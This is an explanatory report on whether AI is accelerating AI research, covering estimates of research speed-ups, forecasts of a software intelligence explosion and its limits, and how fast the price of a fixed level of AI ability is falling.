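The trend is less informative about causes. The earlier increase from 6 to 14 points a year came with a new kind of model, before coding agents did much research. Another good idea from human researchers could produce the same upward bend in the trend as help from AI. A straight line would not prove that AI contributes nothing, since its help might be offsetting the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Outsiders would need records of who, or what, found each improvement to distinguish between these explanations.

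### How much faster researchers would have to work

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by considerably more. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. (Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.)

Models improve through better software and larger training runs. If each used to contribute half of the progress, and training runs keep growing at their old rate, software has to improve three times as fast for the overall rate of progress to double. If software used to contribute two thirds, it has to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three to allow for uncertainty about METR's estimate.

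Researchers also need compute for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, output rises with the square root of labour, so increasing output two to three times with no extra compute takes four to nine times as much labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more help each month. Cotra roughly estimates that AI now makes each researcher about ten times as fast, close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic staff report informally.

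This agreement is weaker support than it seems. Self-reports tend to be too high, and the calculation assumes that AI caused the acceleration instead of testing whether it did. The calculation also depends heavily on how much experiments matter. If labour accounts for a third of research, as Ho and Whitfill estimated from spending, then making software progress two to three times as fast takes 8 to 27 times as much labour.

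The same arithmetic bears on whether a shortage of chips limits research. If compute accounts for half of research spending and the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, σ, is 0.5, unlimited free labour could at most double research output. But if AI has raised the overall pace to 1.8 times the old rate, software must be improving at least 2.2 times as fast as before, which exceeds that limit. So either σ is higher than 0.5, AI is helping researchers learn more from each experiment, or METR credits AI with too much of the acceleration. If METR is right, the shortage of chips is less restrictive than the most pessimistic estimates imply.

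### Is the feedback strong enough to sustain itself?

A doubled pace does not mean that progress would keep accelerating if the growth of staff and chips stopped. Cunningham and colleagues, who wrote before METR published its assessment, tried to answer that question with the data available in September 2026. They applied their three-part condition for self-sustaining acceleration, measuring capability in ECI points:

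returns to research × rise in research effort per ECI point × ECI points gained from better algorithms > 1

They set the returns to research, *r*, at 1. For the last term, they use the relationship between training compute and ECI scores, assuming that doubling algorithmic efficiency raises scores as much as doubling compute. Each doubling then adds about 4.5 points.

Nobody has measured the middle term, so they calculate how large it would have to be for progress to keep its pace. When *r* is 1, each doubling of efficiency takes twice as much research as the last, so the 4.5 points gained from one doubling must double research effort. Each point must therefore add about 15% to research effort, and anything higher would accelerate progress.

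They then roughly estimate the actual figure. Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out alongside Claude Code in February 2025. At that time there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. If it now makes them four times as fast, each point has added about 9%, since 1.09 to the 16th power is 3.97. (The threshold, compounded the same way, is nearer 17%.) The product of the three terms is about 0.56, so by this estimate AI progress was not yet self-sustaining.

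This result is compatible with METR's. In the same model, a 1% improvement in algorithms leads to enough extra research for a further 0.56%, which leads to another 0.31%, and so on, for a total of about 2.3%. Feedback this strong would eventually make software progress more than twice as fast as without AI's help, but the pace would then level off, and it would still depend on growing staff and compute.

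The verdict is sensitive to *r*, which other studies put on both sides of 1:

| r | Rise in research effort needed over 16 ECI points |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 22-fold |
| 1 | 12-fold |
| 1.1 | 9-fold |
| 2.1 | 3-fold |

Ho's estimate that efficiency rises tenfold a year implies an *r* of 2.1. If the estimate is right, a fourfold rise in research effort would be enough for self-sustaining acceleration.

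But making researchers four times as fast raises total research effort less than fourfold, because they still need compute. If labour counts for a third of research, total effort rises only about 1.6-fold, which is too little for any row of the table. Cunningham and colleagues also think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Both points suggest the 9% is too high.

The newer claim of a twelvefold gain changes little, because the models have improved too. Claude Fable 5.2 scores about 32 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so a twelvefold gain works out to about 8% per point, compounded.

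But an average over the whole period can hide a recent rise. Suppose AI made researchers 1.5 times as fast over the first ten of the 16 points and four times as fast by the end. Then each of the first ten points added 4% to their speed, and each of the last six added 18%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to rise in this way. They note that the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2, because the earliest models were almost useless for research. The jump in OpenAI's success rate from 23% to 46% illustrates the same effect, since an agent saves little time until it succeeds often enough for its work to be worth checking. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think self-sustaining acceleration could begin soon, and they recommend measuring the gain from each new model.

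### Easy gains and narrow abilities

The figure could also fall. In *An apple-picking model of AI R&D* (2026), Cunningham and Manish Shetty propose a model in which AI working alone on algorithms quickly runs into diminishing returns. They compare this to an orchard where a crowd of pickers soon strips the lower branches. More pickers of the same height then add little, because only taller pickers can reach the remaining fruit.

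If AI research works like this, each new model would bring a burst of improvements followed by a lull. Measurements soon after a release would exaggerate the model's lasting effect, and running more copies of it would help less and less. Progress would depend on whether one model's easy gains were enough to produce a successor that could find improvements the first could not. The standard model, in which ideas get harder to find at the same rate for everyone, does not capture this. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, which is some evidence against an early lull, though Anthropic redacted its analysis of the possible bottlenecks.

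The improvements may also not extend beyond the kind of work that produced them. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, the feedback loop needs only the narrow capabilities that help improve algorithms. The broad capabilities that matter to the wider economy accelerate only if each gain in efficiency keeps improving them by a similar amount. Suppose efficiency doubles in twelve months, then ten, then eight, and these doublings add ten, seven and four points to a score on a test of broad ability. Algorithms are then improving faster, but the gain in broad ability slows from about 0.8 points a month to 0.5.

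Most of the evidence of acceleration so far concerns narrow tasks. METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, and AI does best at research whose results a computer can check. Cunningham and colleagues think AI agents may keep producing gains of this kind without finding the major breakthroughs that would let models learn efficiently in unfamiliar settings or develop research taste. But they allow that an AI trying only to raise a benchmark score might discover a way for models to learn from far fewer examples and keep learning while in use, which would improve much more than the benchmark score.

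## How fast and how far could an intelligence explosion go?

If AI takes over the research at a leading company, and the returns to research are high enough for progress to accelerate, how much changes in the following year depends on the initial pace, how strongly progress accelerates, and how much room is left for improvement. Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden estimated all three in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They gave about a 60% chance that better software alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. For comparison, about three years separated GPT-2 from the first version of ChatGPT.

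### What goes into the forecast

The forecast starts on the day a company can replace each of its researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, giving the company 900 times as much research labour. It assumes that the company adds no chips after that day and never pauses to check whether a new model is safe or legal. The result depends on four inputs.

| Input | Low | Median | High |
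|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up in software progress | 2 times | 8 times | 32 times |
| Returns to research (r) | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Doublings of the pace when the number of AI researchers doubles (p) | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in years of AI progress at the recent pace | 6 | 11 | 16 |

The initial speed-up is the new pace of software progress relative to the average for 2020 to 2024. It is far less than 900-fold, because experiments still need chips and large teams duplicate work. Forethought assumes that labour and experimental compute matter equally, so making every researcher think 30 times as fast raises the pace by the square root of 30, or 5.5. Having 30 times as many researchers raises it only 2.8-fold, because of the added duplication. Together these changes make progress about 15 times as fast. Five AI researchers surveyed gave guesses that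 imply a speed-up of 10, or 28 when they estimated each source of the gain separately. Davidson and Houlden chose a more cautious median of 8, noting that weaker AI systems may find the easiest improvements before full automation.

Part of this jump may already have happened. METR's assessment implies that AI has made Anthropic's software improve two to three times as fast as before. If that is right, progress would only need to speed up by another factor of 2.7 to 4 to reach eight times the old pace.

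The median *r* of 1.2 comes from a chain of adjustments to Epoch AI's estimate of 1.4 for computer vision. Forethought doubles that figure for gains in capability and raises it to 4 for improvements after the main training. It then lowers the result to 3 because compute for experiments is fixed, and to 1.7 because researchers can no longer look for methods that suit ever larger stocks of chips. Finally, it lowers the figure to 1.2 to allow for software being closer to its limits by 2030. Each step is reasonable, but the answer depends on all of them. Without the doubling for capability, the same chain ends at about 0.6, and progress would slow from the start.

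How far software can improve is the hardest input to estimate. Forethought supposes that the first AI able to do all the research takes 10^28 calculations to train, about 10,000 times as many as a human brain performs in a lifetime of learning. That suggests training could become roughly 10,000 times more efficient, give or take a factor of 100, before it matches human learning. AI could then go further than the brain by learning from more and better-chosen data than anyone meets in a lifetime. It could also use learning rules that brains cannot, because a synapse responds only to what happens nearby.

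Multiplying the guesses for seven such advantages gives a further gain of between 10^4 and 10^14. Davidson and Houlden cut the upper figure to 10^10, partly in case some of the advantages overlap. Together, the two stages could give a gain of 10^6 to 10^16. Effective compute, which combines training compute with software efficiency, has recently risen about tenfold a year, so this gain equals 6 to 16 years of progress at that rate.

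### How the inputs produce 60% and 20%

Each doubling of software takes 2^(p × (1/r − 1)) times as long as the one before. This is the standard model's rule, with *p* weakening the effect. Forethought assumes that software has recently doubled every three months, counting gains in both ability and efficiency. At the median values, the first doubling after automation therefore takes 11 days, and the next takes 3.4% less time.

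Such a mild acceleration would not last long. In the model, *r* falls by the same amount with every doubling and reaches zero at the limits of software. If *r* starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 after a sixth of the doublings needed to reach those limits, and progress slows from then on.

Davidson and Houlden ran the model many times with random values from these ranges. In 57% of the runs, at least three years of progress fitted into one year, and in 18% at least ten years did. In 41% of all runs, three years of progress took four months or less.

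This result mainly reflects guesses about the initial speed-up, meaning how much faster research would go on the day AI took it over. Forethought assumes that software has supplied half of past AI progress, so fitting three years of AI progress into one requires software to improve six times as fast as before, and fitting in ten years requires twenty times. If the pace stayed constant after the initial jump, the range of 2 to 32 would give probabilities of 60% and 17%. The runs in which progress accelerates roughly cancel out those in which it slows down.

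Forethought notes that some forecasters expect a faster explosion than it does, and others a smaller one. The philosopher Nick Bostrom thought in 2014 that AI might go from human level to superintelligence within days or weeks. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt that a software intelligence explosion would last beyond a tenfold gain in efficiency. Forethought's own model gives about a 20% chance of an explosion faster than the central scenario of *AI 2027*, a widely read forecast from 2025.

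### Are the numbers too precise?

In an online discussion of the forecast, one critic objected that its statistics were far more elaborate than the evidence justified. Davidson and Houlden guessed, for example, that fundamental improvements on the brain's learning algorithm would bring a 3- to 30-fold gain. The critic asked why the figure could not be 300 or three million, since the known laws of physics barely limit it. The critic also worried that readers would mistake a formal presentation for evidence.

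Davidson conceded much of this and agreed that the paper had probably understated the uncertainty. Its estimates of the limits were guesses by people with relevant expertise, which others then reviewed. Davidson added warnings to the paper and removed a claim to forecast "exactly" how dramatic the explosion would be, but defended the simulation, which is only four lines of code, because a precise model lets other people change the assumptions and see what follows.

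After another reader suggested that the limits might be further away, Davidson raised the upper bound on gains beyond human learning from 10^10 to 10^16. This hardly affected the chance of fitting three years of AI progress into one, but it added about ten percentage points to the chance of fitting ten years into one. The chance of ten years was also higher, at 32%, in a version of the model where AI's help builds up over five years before full automation. That version starts with a higher *r* and more distant limits.

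The criticism is therefore strongest against the 20% figure. The 60% figure depends much less on the limits of software, but it still depends on the initial speed-up, and much of the evidence for that is the opinion of a few researchers. The model also sets the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute at 1. If the true value is lower, a shortage of chips for experiments could keep the initial speed-up well below eight.

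### Why infinite growth needs ever shorter rounds

In Solomonoff's 1985 model, as in Yudkowsky's 1996 argument, AI systems speed up the computers they run on, so each doubling of computing speed takes half as long as the one before. The first takes two years, the second one year, the third six months, and so on. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 4, so computers would pass every finite speed within four years. The first ten doublings would take all but the last day and a half of that time.

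Ord shows that the infinity arises because the steps get shorter, and that it hardly depends on the size of the gains. He calls the length of one round of the feedback loop, from one AI system to its improved successor, the *generation time*. If every generation takes at least six months, at most ten fit into five years. Each adds a finite gain, so the total after five years is finite, however quickly the gains grow.

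In the table, the first generation always takes six months and doubles the AI's ability.

| Time since the start | Six-month generations, each doubling ability | Six-month generations, multiplying ability by 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on | Generations that halve in length, each doubling ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 9 months | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 10.5 months | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 1 year | 4 | 8 | Past every finite level |
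| 2 years | 16 | 1,024 | – |
| 5 years | 1,024 | 36 quadrillion | – |

If each generation takes the same amount of time but brings a larger gain than the last, ability rises faster than any exponential curve because its growth rate keeps rising, though it remains finite at every date. When each generation takes half as long as the one before, the curve has a vertical asymptote, meaning that ability rises without limit as a fixed date approaches, here the end of the first year.

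Growth can become infinite in a finite time only if generation times shrink towards zero quickly enough. If successive generations take a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter and so on, a million of them take about 14 years, and the total time grows without limit. If they take a year, a quarter, a ninth, a sixteenth and so on, infinitely many fit into less than 20 months. Ord proves that growth becomes infinite in the second case even if each generation adds only the same fixed amount of ability, whereas in the first case no gain per generation is large enough to make this happen.

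The standard equation leaves out this requirement because it treats progress as continuous, with every improvement speeding up research immediately. At an *r* of 2, it therefore fits infinitely many doublings into 3.4 years. With any minimum generation time, the same feedback would still make the growth rate rise, but the number of doublings in that period would be finite.

Shrinking doubling times therefore don't show that growth is approaching an asymptote. In the table's middle case, ability doubles once in the first six months, twice in the next six and three times in the six after that, so the doubling time falls from six months to three and then to two. It keeps falling towards zero even though the generation time never changes.

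Ord thinks it very unlikely that the time between AI generations can get arbitrarily close to zero. He describes a possible path in which AI improves at a steady exponential rate while people do the research. As AI takes over the research, generations become shorter and the growth rate climbs. Once generations cannot get any shorter, growth settles into a much faster exponential, then levels off as AI approaches some ceiling. Growth could still be extremely fast. If each generation doubles ability and generations shrink from a year to a month, ability goes from doubling each year to growing about 4,000-fold a year.

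### How short could a generation be?

Feedback loops in AI research take from seconds to decades, according to Ord. An AI agent can redesign its own *scaffold*, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions, in seconds. Improving pretraining takes months, and developing a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips could take decades. The shortest loops improve only a small part of the system, so Ord expects them to soon stop producing gains unless something also improves the model itself. Experiments fall between these extremes. The small training runs that Gundlach and colleagues used to compare transformers with older designs took three days, but testing a method at full size can take as long as training a new model.

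Training time is the most obvious obstacle to short generations. In early 2025 a leading model took about three months to train, according to Davidson's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025). Davidson argues that retraining would slow an intelligence explosion but not block it, because a laboratory can use some of its efficiency gains to shorten training.

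Suppose software has to double five times before AI improves it twice as fast. Accounting for the time needed to retrain models adds a sixth doubling, which would let the laboratory train an equally capable model with half the compute, and so in half the time. The whole cycle would then be twice as fast after six doublings instead of five, so the acceleration would take about 20% longer. Retraining matters more in extreme scenarios. If one doubling were enough to double the pace of research, retraining would raise the requirement to two. At Davidson and Houlden's median values, the requirement is about twenty doublings, and retraining adds only one. Including retraining in their forecast hardly changed the results.

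Retraining delays an explosion more if automation arrives suddenly, while training runs are still long. Forethought simulated this case with software improving about ten times as fast as in early 2025. Simulated software progress reached infinity after about 5 months without retraining, compared with 10 months if the first training run lasted 30 days and 16 months if it lasted 100 days. Davidson concluded that an explosion lasting less than 10 months was unlikely unless training runs had already become much shorter, or laboratories could gain a lot from improvements that need no retraining, such as better tools and more efficient inference.

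This argument is convincing only while training times can keep halving. Ten halvings would cut a 100-day run to less than two and a half hours. Each halving requires the laboratory to split the work efficiently among its chips, and Davidson accepts that retraining could slow an explosion much more if laboratories can't do this. The time needed for retraining would then set a minimum generation time. If each new model improved on the last by the same percentage, growth would settle at a steady exponential rate. Ord suggests that governments could require leading laboratories to report their generation times, which would show how close they were to that minimum.

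### Software, chip technology and chip production

Researchers distinguish three kinds of intelligence explosion. In the first, AI would improve only software. In the second, it would also improve chip technology, and in the third and broadest, it would also help produce more chips.

The software loop is the fastest because it needs no new equipment. Each round of the loop may take months if it includes training a new model, or much less time if it does not. The loop could also happen inside a single company. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* warns that AI progress could then accelerate rapidly before most of the world knew, and that economic and military power might become concentrated in a few companies or countries.

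The chip-technology loop is slower. AI might produce a better design for an existing production line within months, but a new manufacturing process often requires new machines and a new factory, which take years to build. However, the feedback may be stronger. The historical *r* for computer hardware is about 5 to 7, far above most estimates for AI software, so better chips could sustain an acceleration that software alone could not.

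Chips also seem to have plenty of room to improve. By Davidson's rough estimate, a human brain performs about 50 trillion calculations per joule of energy, slightly more than today's best chips. The physical limit for conventional computing is about 600,000 times higher. But sustaining Moore's law has taken growing amounts of money as well as labour, and Ord expects practical limits on how quickly companies can produce each new generation of chips.

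The chip-production loop is the slowest because it depends on building factories, their specialised machines and the power stations to supply them. Each round takes years, and people would have to do much of the physical work until robots could. The loop also needs money and materials from the wider economy. But unlike the other two loops, it would add chips, which would relieve the shortage of compute for experiments. A software explosion that stalled for lack of chips could therefore resume, though only as fast as new factories opened.

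### Where an explosion might stop

An intelligence explosion could end well below the highest intelligence that physics allows. Ord points out that the best possible neural network may be much less capable than some other kind of AI running on the same chips. Training data could also limit the explosion, since much of what people know is not written down.

Data could become a bigger problem once AI is better than people at a task. Companies now improve their models with examples from human experts and with practice problems based on software that people have written. Neither includes work beyond human ability, so AI would have to produce its own examples. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* argues that this would slow an explosion but not stop it, because reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, can already produce data of superhuman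 quality.

AI companies can also spend heavily on data. In Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, Davidson predicts that "the market economy will find a way". That is plausible for data that human experts can supply, but companies cannot buy examples of work that nobody can do. Reinforcement learning is a better answer, though it works best where a computer can check the results. In the same article, Tom Reed, a former researcher at the AI governance organisation GovAI, is more sceptical. He thinks the need for data would certainly slow an explosion, since AI must have data to master AI research in the first place.

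Some measures of ability could become infinite without an explosion in intelligence. Ord compares METR's time horizon to the average time a machine runs before it fails, which becomes infinite if the machine never fails. A model with an infinite time horizon could do the kinds of task in METR's tests with perfect reliability, however long the tasks were. But it might still learn slowly from new examples or lack creativity, and another system might solve much harder problems with less compute.

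Very high intelligence would not immediately make AI good at every job, either. In a July 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin, Ord said that AI improving itself would probably not cause an intelligence explosion, though he found one credible. If it did, he thought the resulting system might resemble an exceptionally bright graduate, the best candidate for any entry-level job but not ready to run Apple. It would still have to learn a company's culture and earn people's trust. Ord guessed that reaching the level of senior staff could take from six months to 20 years, depending on the job. Many copies could shorten this by pooling their experience, but they could not learn from events that had not happened yet.

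## How fast does the price of a given level of AI ability fall?

Faster research would make AI cheaper to run, but prices have been falling steeply for years without an intelligence explosion. Sam Altman says that a given level of AI ability becomes about ten times cheaper every year. In the best measurements, the price falls by a factor of about 5 to 13 a year on tests of science, mathematics and games, so his figure is reasonable for that kind of work. The data on software engineering are too sparse for a useful estimate. Better algorithms seem to make AI about three times cheaper each year, and cheaper chips and stronger competition account for the rest.

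### Following one score over time

To measure how the price of a given level of ability changes, researchers choose a benchmark score, find the cheapest model that reaches it at each date, and fit a trend line to the prices. *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (Adamczewski, 2025) does this for six benchmarks. The table shows the price of reaching one of the scores, GPT-4's 33% on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions. The prices blend the charges for input and output tokens.

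| Date | Cheapest model scoring at least 33% | Its score | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 33% | $37.50 |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | $15.00 |
| February 2024 | Mistral Large | 36% | $6.00 |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | 33% | $0.50 |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 39% | $0.13 |
| December 2024 | Phi 4 | 53% | $0.12 |

The price fell about 300-fold in 21 months. The first and last prices alone give a 27-fold fall per year, while Epoch AI's trend line through all six prices gives a 40-fold fall. The standard was also low, since each question has four possible answers and guessing would score about 25%.

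Across the six benchmarks and several levels of performance, prices fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year. The highest rates come from short periods. For example, matching GPT-4o's score on the same science questions cost $7.50 per million tokens in May 2024 and $0.12 that December. The trend line fell about 50-fold in those seven months, a rate of nearly 900-fold a year, though no price in the data fell that much in a year. Epoch AI warned that the fastest declines were recent and might not persist.

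The price per token also leaves out how many tokens a model needs. Suppose an old model costs $10 per million tokens and uses 1,000 tokens per answer. Its successor costs $2 per million but uses 10,000 per answer because it reasons at length. The price per token has fallen fivefold, but the price of an answer has risen from one cent to two.

Per-token prices can also understate the fall. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. That December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. GPT-5.2's price per token was higher, but the same score cost about a third as much, according to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026). A threefold fall in eight months is equivalent to about a fivefold fall per year.

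In the same article, Epoch AI said that its 2025 analysis was not ideal evidence because it did not account for reasoning models, or for tasks where a longer answer is worth paying for. The analysis was also probably unusually vulnerable to companies tuning their models to benchmarks, and to test questions leaking into training data. Epoch AI's new rough estimate was that the price falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year.

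### The price of a whole test

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) avoided the token problem by calculating the cost of running an entire benchmark. They multiplied each model's token counts from Epoch AI by the lowest price any provider charged at the time. They took the prices, which run from April 2024 to November 2025, from archived copies of Artificial Analysis, a price-comparison site. For the science questions, this gave 138 prices for 93 models.

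They then fitted an equation of this form:

log(price of running the test) = *a* + *b* × logit(score) + *c* × time

*b* measures how much more a better score costs, and *c* measures how the price of a constant score changes each year. For the science questions, *c* is about −1.67, so the price falls by a factor of e^1.67, or 5.3, each year. The logit, ln(score ÷ (1 − score)), stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where further gains are harder, so an improvement from 90% to 95% counts about as much as one from 50% to 68%.

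The main estimates use only the best-value models, leaving out any that an earlier model had beaten on both score and price. Anyone can download and run *open-weight* models.

| Benchmark | Yearly fall, best-value models | 90% range | Best-value open-weight models only | All models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 5.3 times | 2.4–11.5 | 4.6 times | 3.8 times |
| Mock AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7 times | 5.3–25.9 | 4.7 times | 7.0 times |
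| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 4.7 times | 0.7–32 | Too few models | 1.6 times |

Gundlach and colleagues summarise this as prices falling by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. The estimate for programming uses only 13 prices, and its range extends below 1, so the data don't rule out a price rise. This is a serious gap, because programming is one of the main things companies buy AI for and is the work that matters most for AI research.

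They give three reasons their estimates are lower than those in Epoch AI's 2025 analysis. They counted the extra tokens that reasoning models use. Their data start in April 2024, after what may have been an unusually rapid early fall. And they had almost ten times as many models for each benchmark, so the trend depends less on a few cheap releases.

The rate still varied with the level of performance. The price fell 31-fold a year for models in the highest band of science scores, but only 1.7-fold a year for those in the lowest.

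The newest estimate, from Roodman's *The plunging price of thought* (2026), is a little higher. Across five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill, the cost of a given level of performance has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. At that rate, a task that costs $100 today would cost about $8 in a year and 60 cents in two. Roodman found that the prices of electricity, computing, batteries and DNA sequencing never fell as fast. His data begin about a year before Gundlach and colleagues' data, which may explain part of the difference between the estimates.

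Studies that do not hold ability fixed give much slower rates. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, sorted models into price tiers and found that prices in the cheapest tier halved every 1.1 years, or fell by a factor of 1.9 a year. Prices in the most expensive tier followed no clear trend. The cheapest tier covers models priced below 50 cents per million input tokens. A model whose price drops from $5 to 40 cents moves into that tier, so the fall does not appear in either tier's trend. The models in each tier also become much more capable over time. Du's figures describe what sellers charge for their product lines, and they do not contradict the faster fall in prices for a fixed level of ability.

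### Algorithms, chips and competition

The causes of the fall affect how long it can last, and only better algorithms contribute to a software intelligence explosion. Suppose a company charges $10 for a job that costs it $4. A new rival could force the price down to $4, but the price can fall further only if the job becomes cheaper to do.

Gundlach and colleagues used open-weight models to separate these causes. Any company with suitable chips can offer an open-weight model, and customers can switch if one charges too much, so the lowest price should be close to the cost of running the model. OpenAI can charge well above cost for GPT-5.2 because only it can sell the model or license others to do so. Open-weight prices are a guide to the whole industry only if open-weight models keep up with closed ones. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models have been about four months behind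 since January 2026.

For the science questions, the price of the best-value open-weight models fell by a factor of 4.6 a year. Chips with the same performance became about 1.4 times cheaper each year, leaving a factor of about 3.2 from better algorithms. Gundlach and colleagues attribute the difference in how fast prices fell between open-weight models and other models to competition.

| Cause | Science questions | Competition mathematics |
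|---|---|---|
| Better algorithms | 3.2 times | 3.3 times |
| Cheaper chips | 1.4 times | 1.4 times |
| Competition | 1.2 times | 2.5 times |
| Combined yearly fall | 5.3 times | 11.7 times |

"Algorithms" here means every technical improvement except cheaper chips, including better training data. The two estimates for algorithms agree closely, but the two for competition differ. They should agree, because the same companies sell the same models at the same token prices for science and for mathematics, so a cut in their profit margins would reduce both costs equally. Either the data are too noisy to isolate the effect of competition, or closed models made technical progress in mathematics that open-weight models did not match.

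The threefold figure also depends on counting only the best-value models. Among all open-weight models, the price of a given science score fell just 1.2-fold a year, less than chips improved. Gundlach and colleagues point out that developers often have other goals, such as speed or skills the benchmark does not test. That is a fair reason to prefer the best-value models, since they show what was possible, but the typical model improved much less.

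In an earlier analysis, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues used a different benchmark and estimated that technical progress made inference 3 to 10 times cheaper each year. Readers questioned whether the cheapest provider's price equals its cost, because providers also compete on speed. Using more chips to answer each customer faster raises the cost of a token. The researchers agreed that many providers price for speed, and hoped that choosing the cheapest provider reduced the problem.

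### How an answer becomes cheaper

A language model consists of *parameters*, the numbers that training sets. To produce each token, the chips must fetch the parameters from memory and calculate with them. The cost of a task is therefore roughly the product of three things:

cost = tokens used × parameters used per token × cost per parameter

Savings on each multiply. Cutting all three by 40% makes a task 4.6 times cheaper.

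*Distillation* reduces the number of parameters. A company has a large model write out its reasoning on many problems, then trains a small model to imitate that reasoning. The small model learns from worked solutions it could not have found on its own, and it costs much less to run.

Mixture-of-experts models save computation by using only part of the network for each token. A small part of the network selects which groups of parameters, called experts, to use. Du cites a DeepSeek model that uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters at a time, so each token takes about an eighteenth of the computation that using them all would take. The saving at equal ability is smaller, because a conventional model would need fewer than 671 billion parameters to perform as well.

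Gundlach and colleagues compared open-weight models and found that mixture-of-experts models usually gave the best value at higher science scores, while conventional models were cheaper at the lowest scores. They suggest that each expert may need some minimum size to be useful. They also caution that the mixture-of-experts models tended to be newer, so other improvements may explain some of their advantage.

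Shorter reasoning uses fewer tokens. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic made Claude's reasoning much less wordy between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 to complete tasks efficiently as well as correctly. In the FrontierMath example, GPT-5.2 needed only about an eighth as many tokens as o4-mini, which suggests how much this can save.

Better serving software gets more tokens from the same chips. OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) describes four methods:

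- Load balancing sends each request to chips with spare capacity, so that fewer sit idle.
- Caching stores the results of processing earlier text. An agent that makes thirty requests in one task can then avoid processing the whole conversation thirty times.
- Faster kernels, the low-level programs that carry out a model's calculations, cut the total cost of serving by 20%.
- In speculative decoding, a small model guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks them all at once, which is quicker than producing them one by one. Improvements to the small model made token generation over 15% more efficient.

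OpenAI's own model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did much of this work. It rewrote kernels and ran hundreds of experiments on the small guessing model, while people directed the process. This is a modest example of AI making AI cheaper to run. If the two savings with published figures multiply, they reduce costs by about 30%, which would let the same chips do about 1.4 times as much work.

The last factor is the chips themselves. Since 2023, a dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49% more computing power each year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. The gains come in jumps, with performance per dollar hardly changing until mid-2024 and then roughly doubling as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

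Computing power alone understates how much chips have improved for inference, which also depends on memory and on how fast chips exchange data. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) takes these into account. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* finds that the capacity of AI chips to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year in which their raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. For running agents, chips therefore improved about 1.8 times as much as their raw computing power suggests. If the same was true in 2024 and 2025, chips would explain a yearly price fall of about 2.5-fold instead of 1.4-fold, and the part left for algorithms would drop from about 3.2-fold to 1.8-fold. This is only an illustration because the periods differ, but it suggests that threefold a year may be too high an estimate for algorithms.

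### Prices in late 2026

Leading companies cut their prices sharply in the summer and autumn of 2026, as Woolf (2026) records in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*. Companies charge separately for new input, output, and cached input, which is text the model has already processed. According to Woolf, cached input makes up 96% to 99% of coding agents' token expenditure, because an agent rereads the whole conversation at every step.

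The last column of the table shows what a coding task with 10 million cached tokens, 200,000 new input tokens and 50,000 output tokens would cost at these prices. It assumes that every model uses the same number of tokens, but in practice the number varies between models.

| Model | Date of price (2026) | New input, per million | Output, per million | Cached input, per million | Cost of the task |
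|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash (open-weight) | April | $0.14 | $0.28 | $0.0028 | $0.07 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June | $10 | $50 | $1.00 | $14.50 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, at launch | June | $1 | $6 | $0.10 | $1.50 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, after price cut | July | $0.20 | $1.20 | $0.02 | $0.30 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September | $10 | $50 | $0.25 | $7.00 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | $10 | $50 | $1.00 | $14.50 |
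| Claude Opus 5.5 | September | $4 | $20 | $0.20 | $3.80 |
| GPT-6 Luna | September | $0.10 | $0.50 | $0.01 | $0.15 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | September | $2 | $10 | $0.10 | $1.90 |

New input and output cost the same with Fable 5.1 as with Fable 5, but the task costs half as much because cached input is cheaper. Woolf judges that GPT-6.1 Sol performs about as well as GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released less than four weeks earlier. If so, the price of that level of ability fell by a factor of nearly eight within a month. Woolf's comparison is one programmer's impression, not a benchmark result.

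It is hard to tell how much of these price cuts reflects lower costs. Anthropic says Opus 5.5 "requires less compute to serve than Opus 5". Woolf sees the cuts partly as a price war, in which OpenAI and Anthropic respond to each other and to Chinese open-weight models, and customers can switch models by changing a setting.

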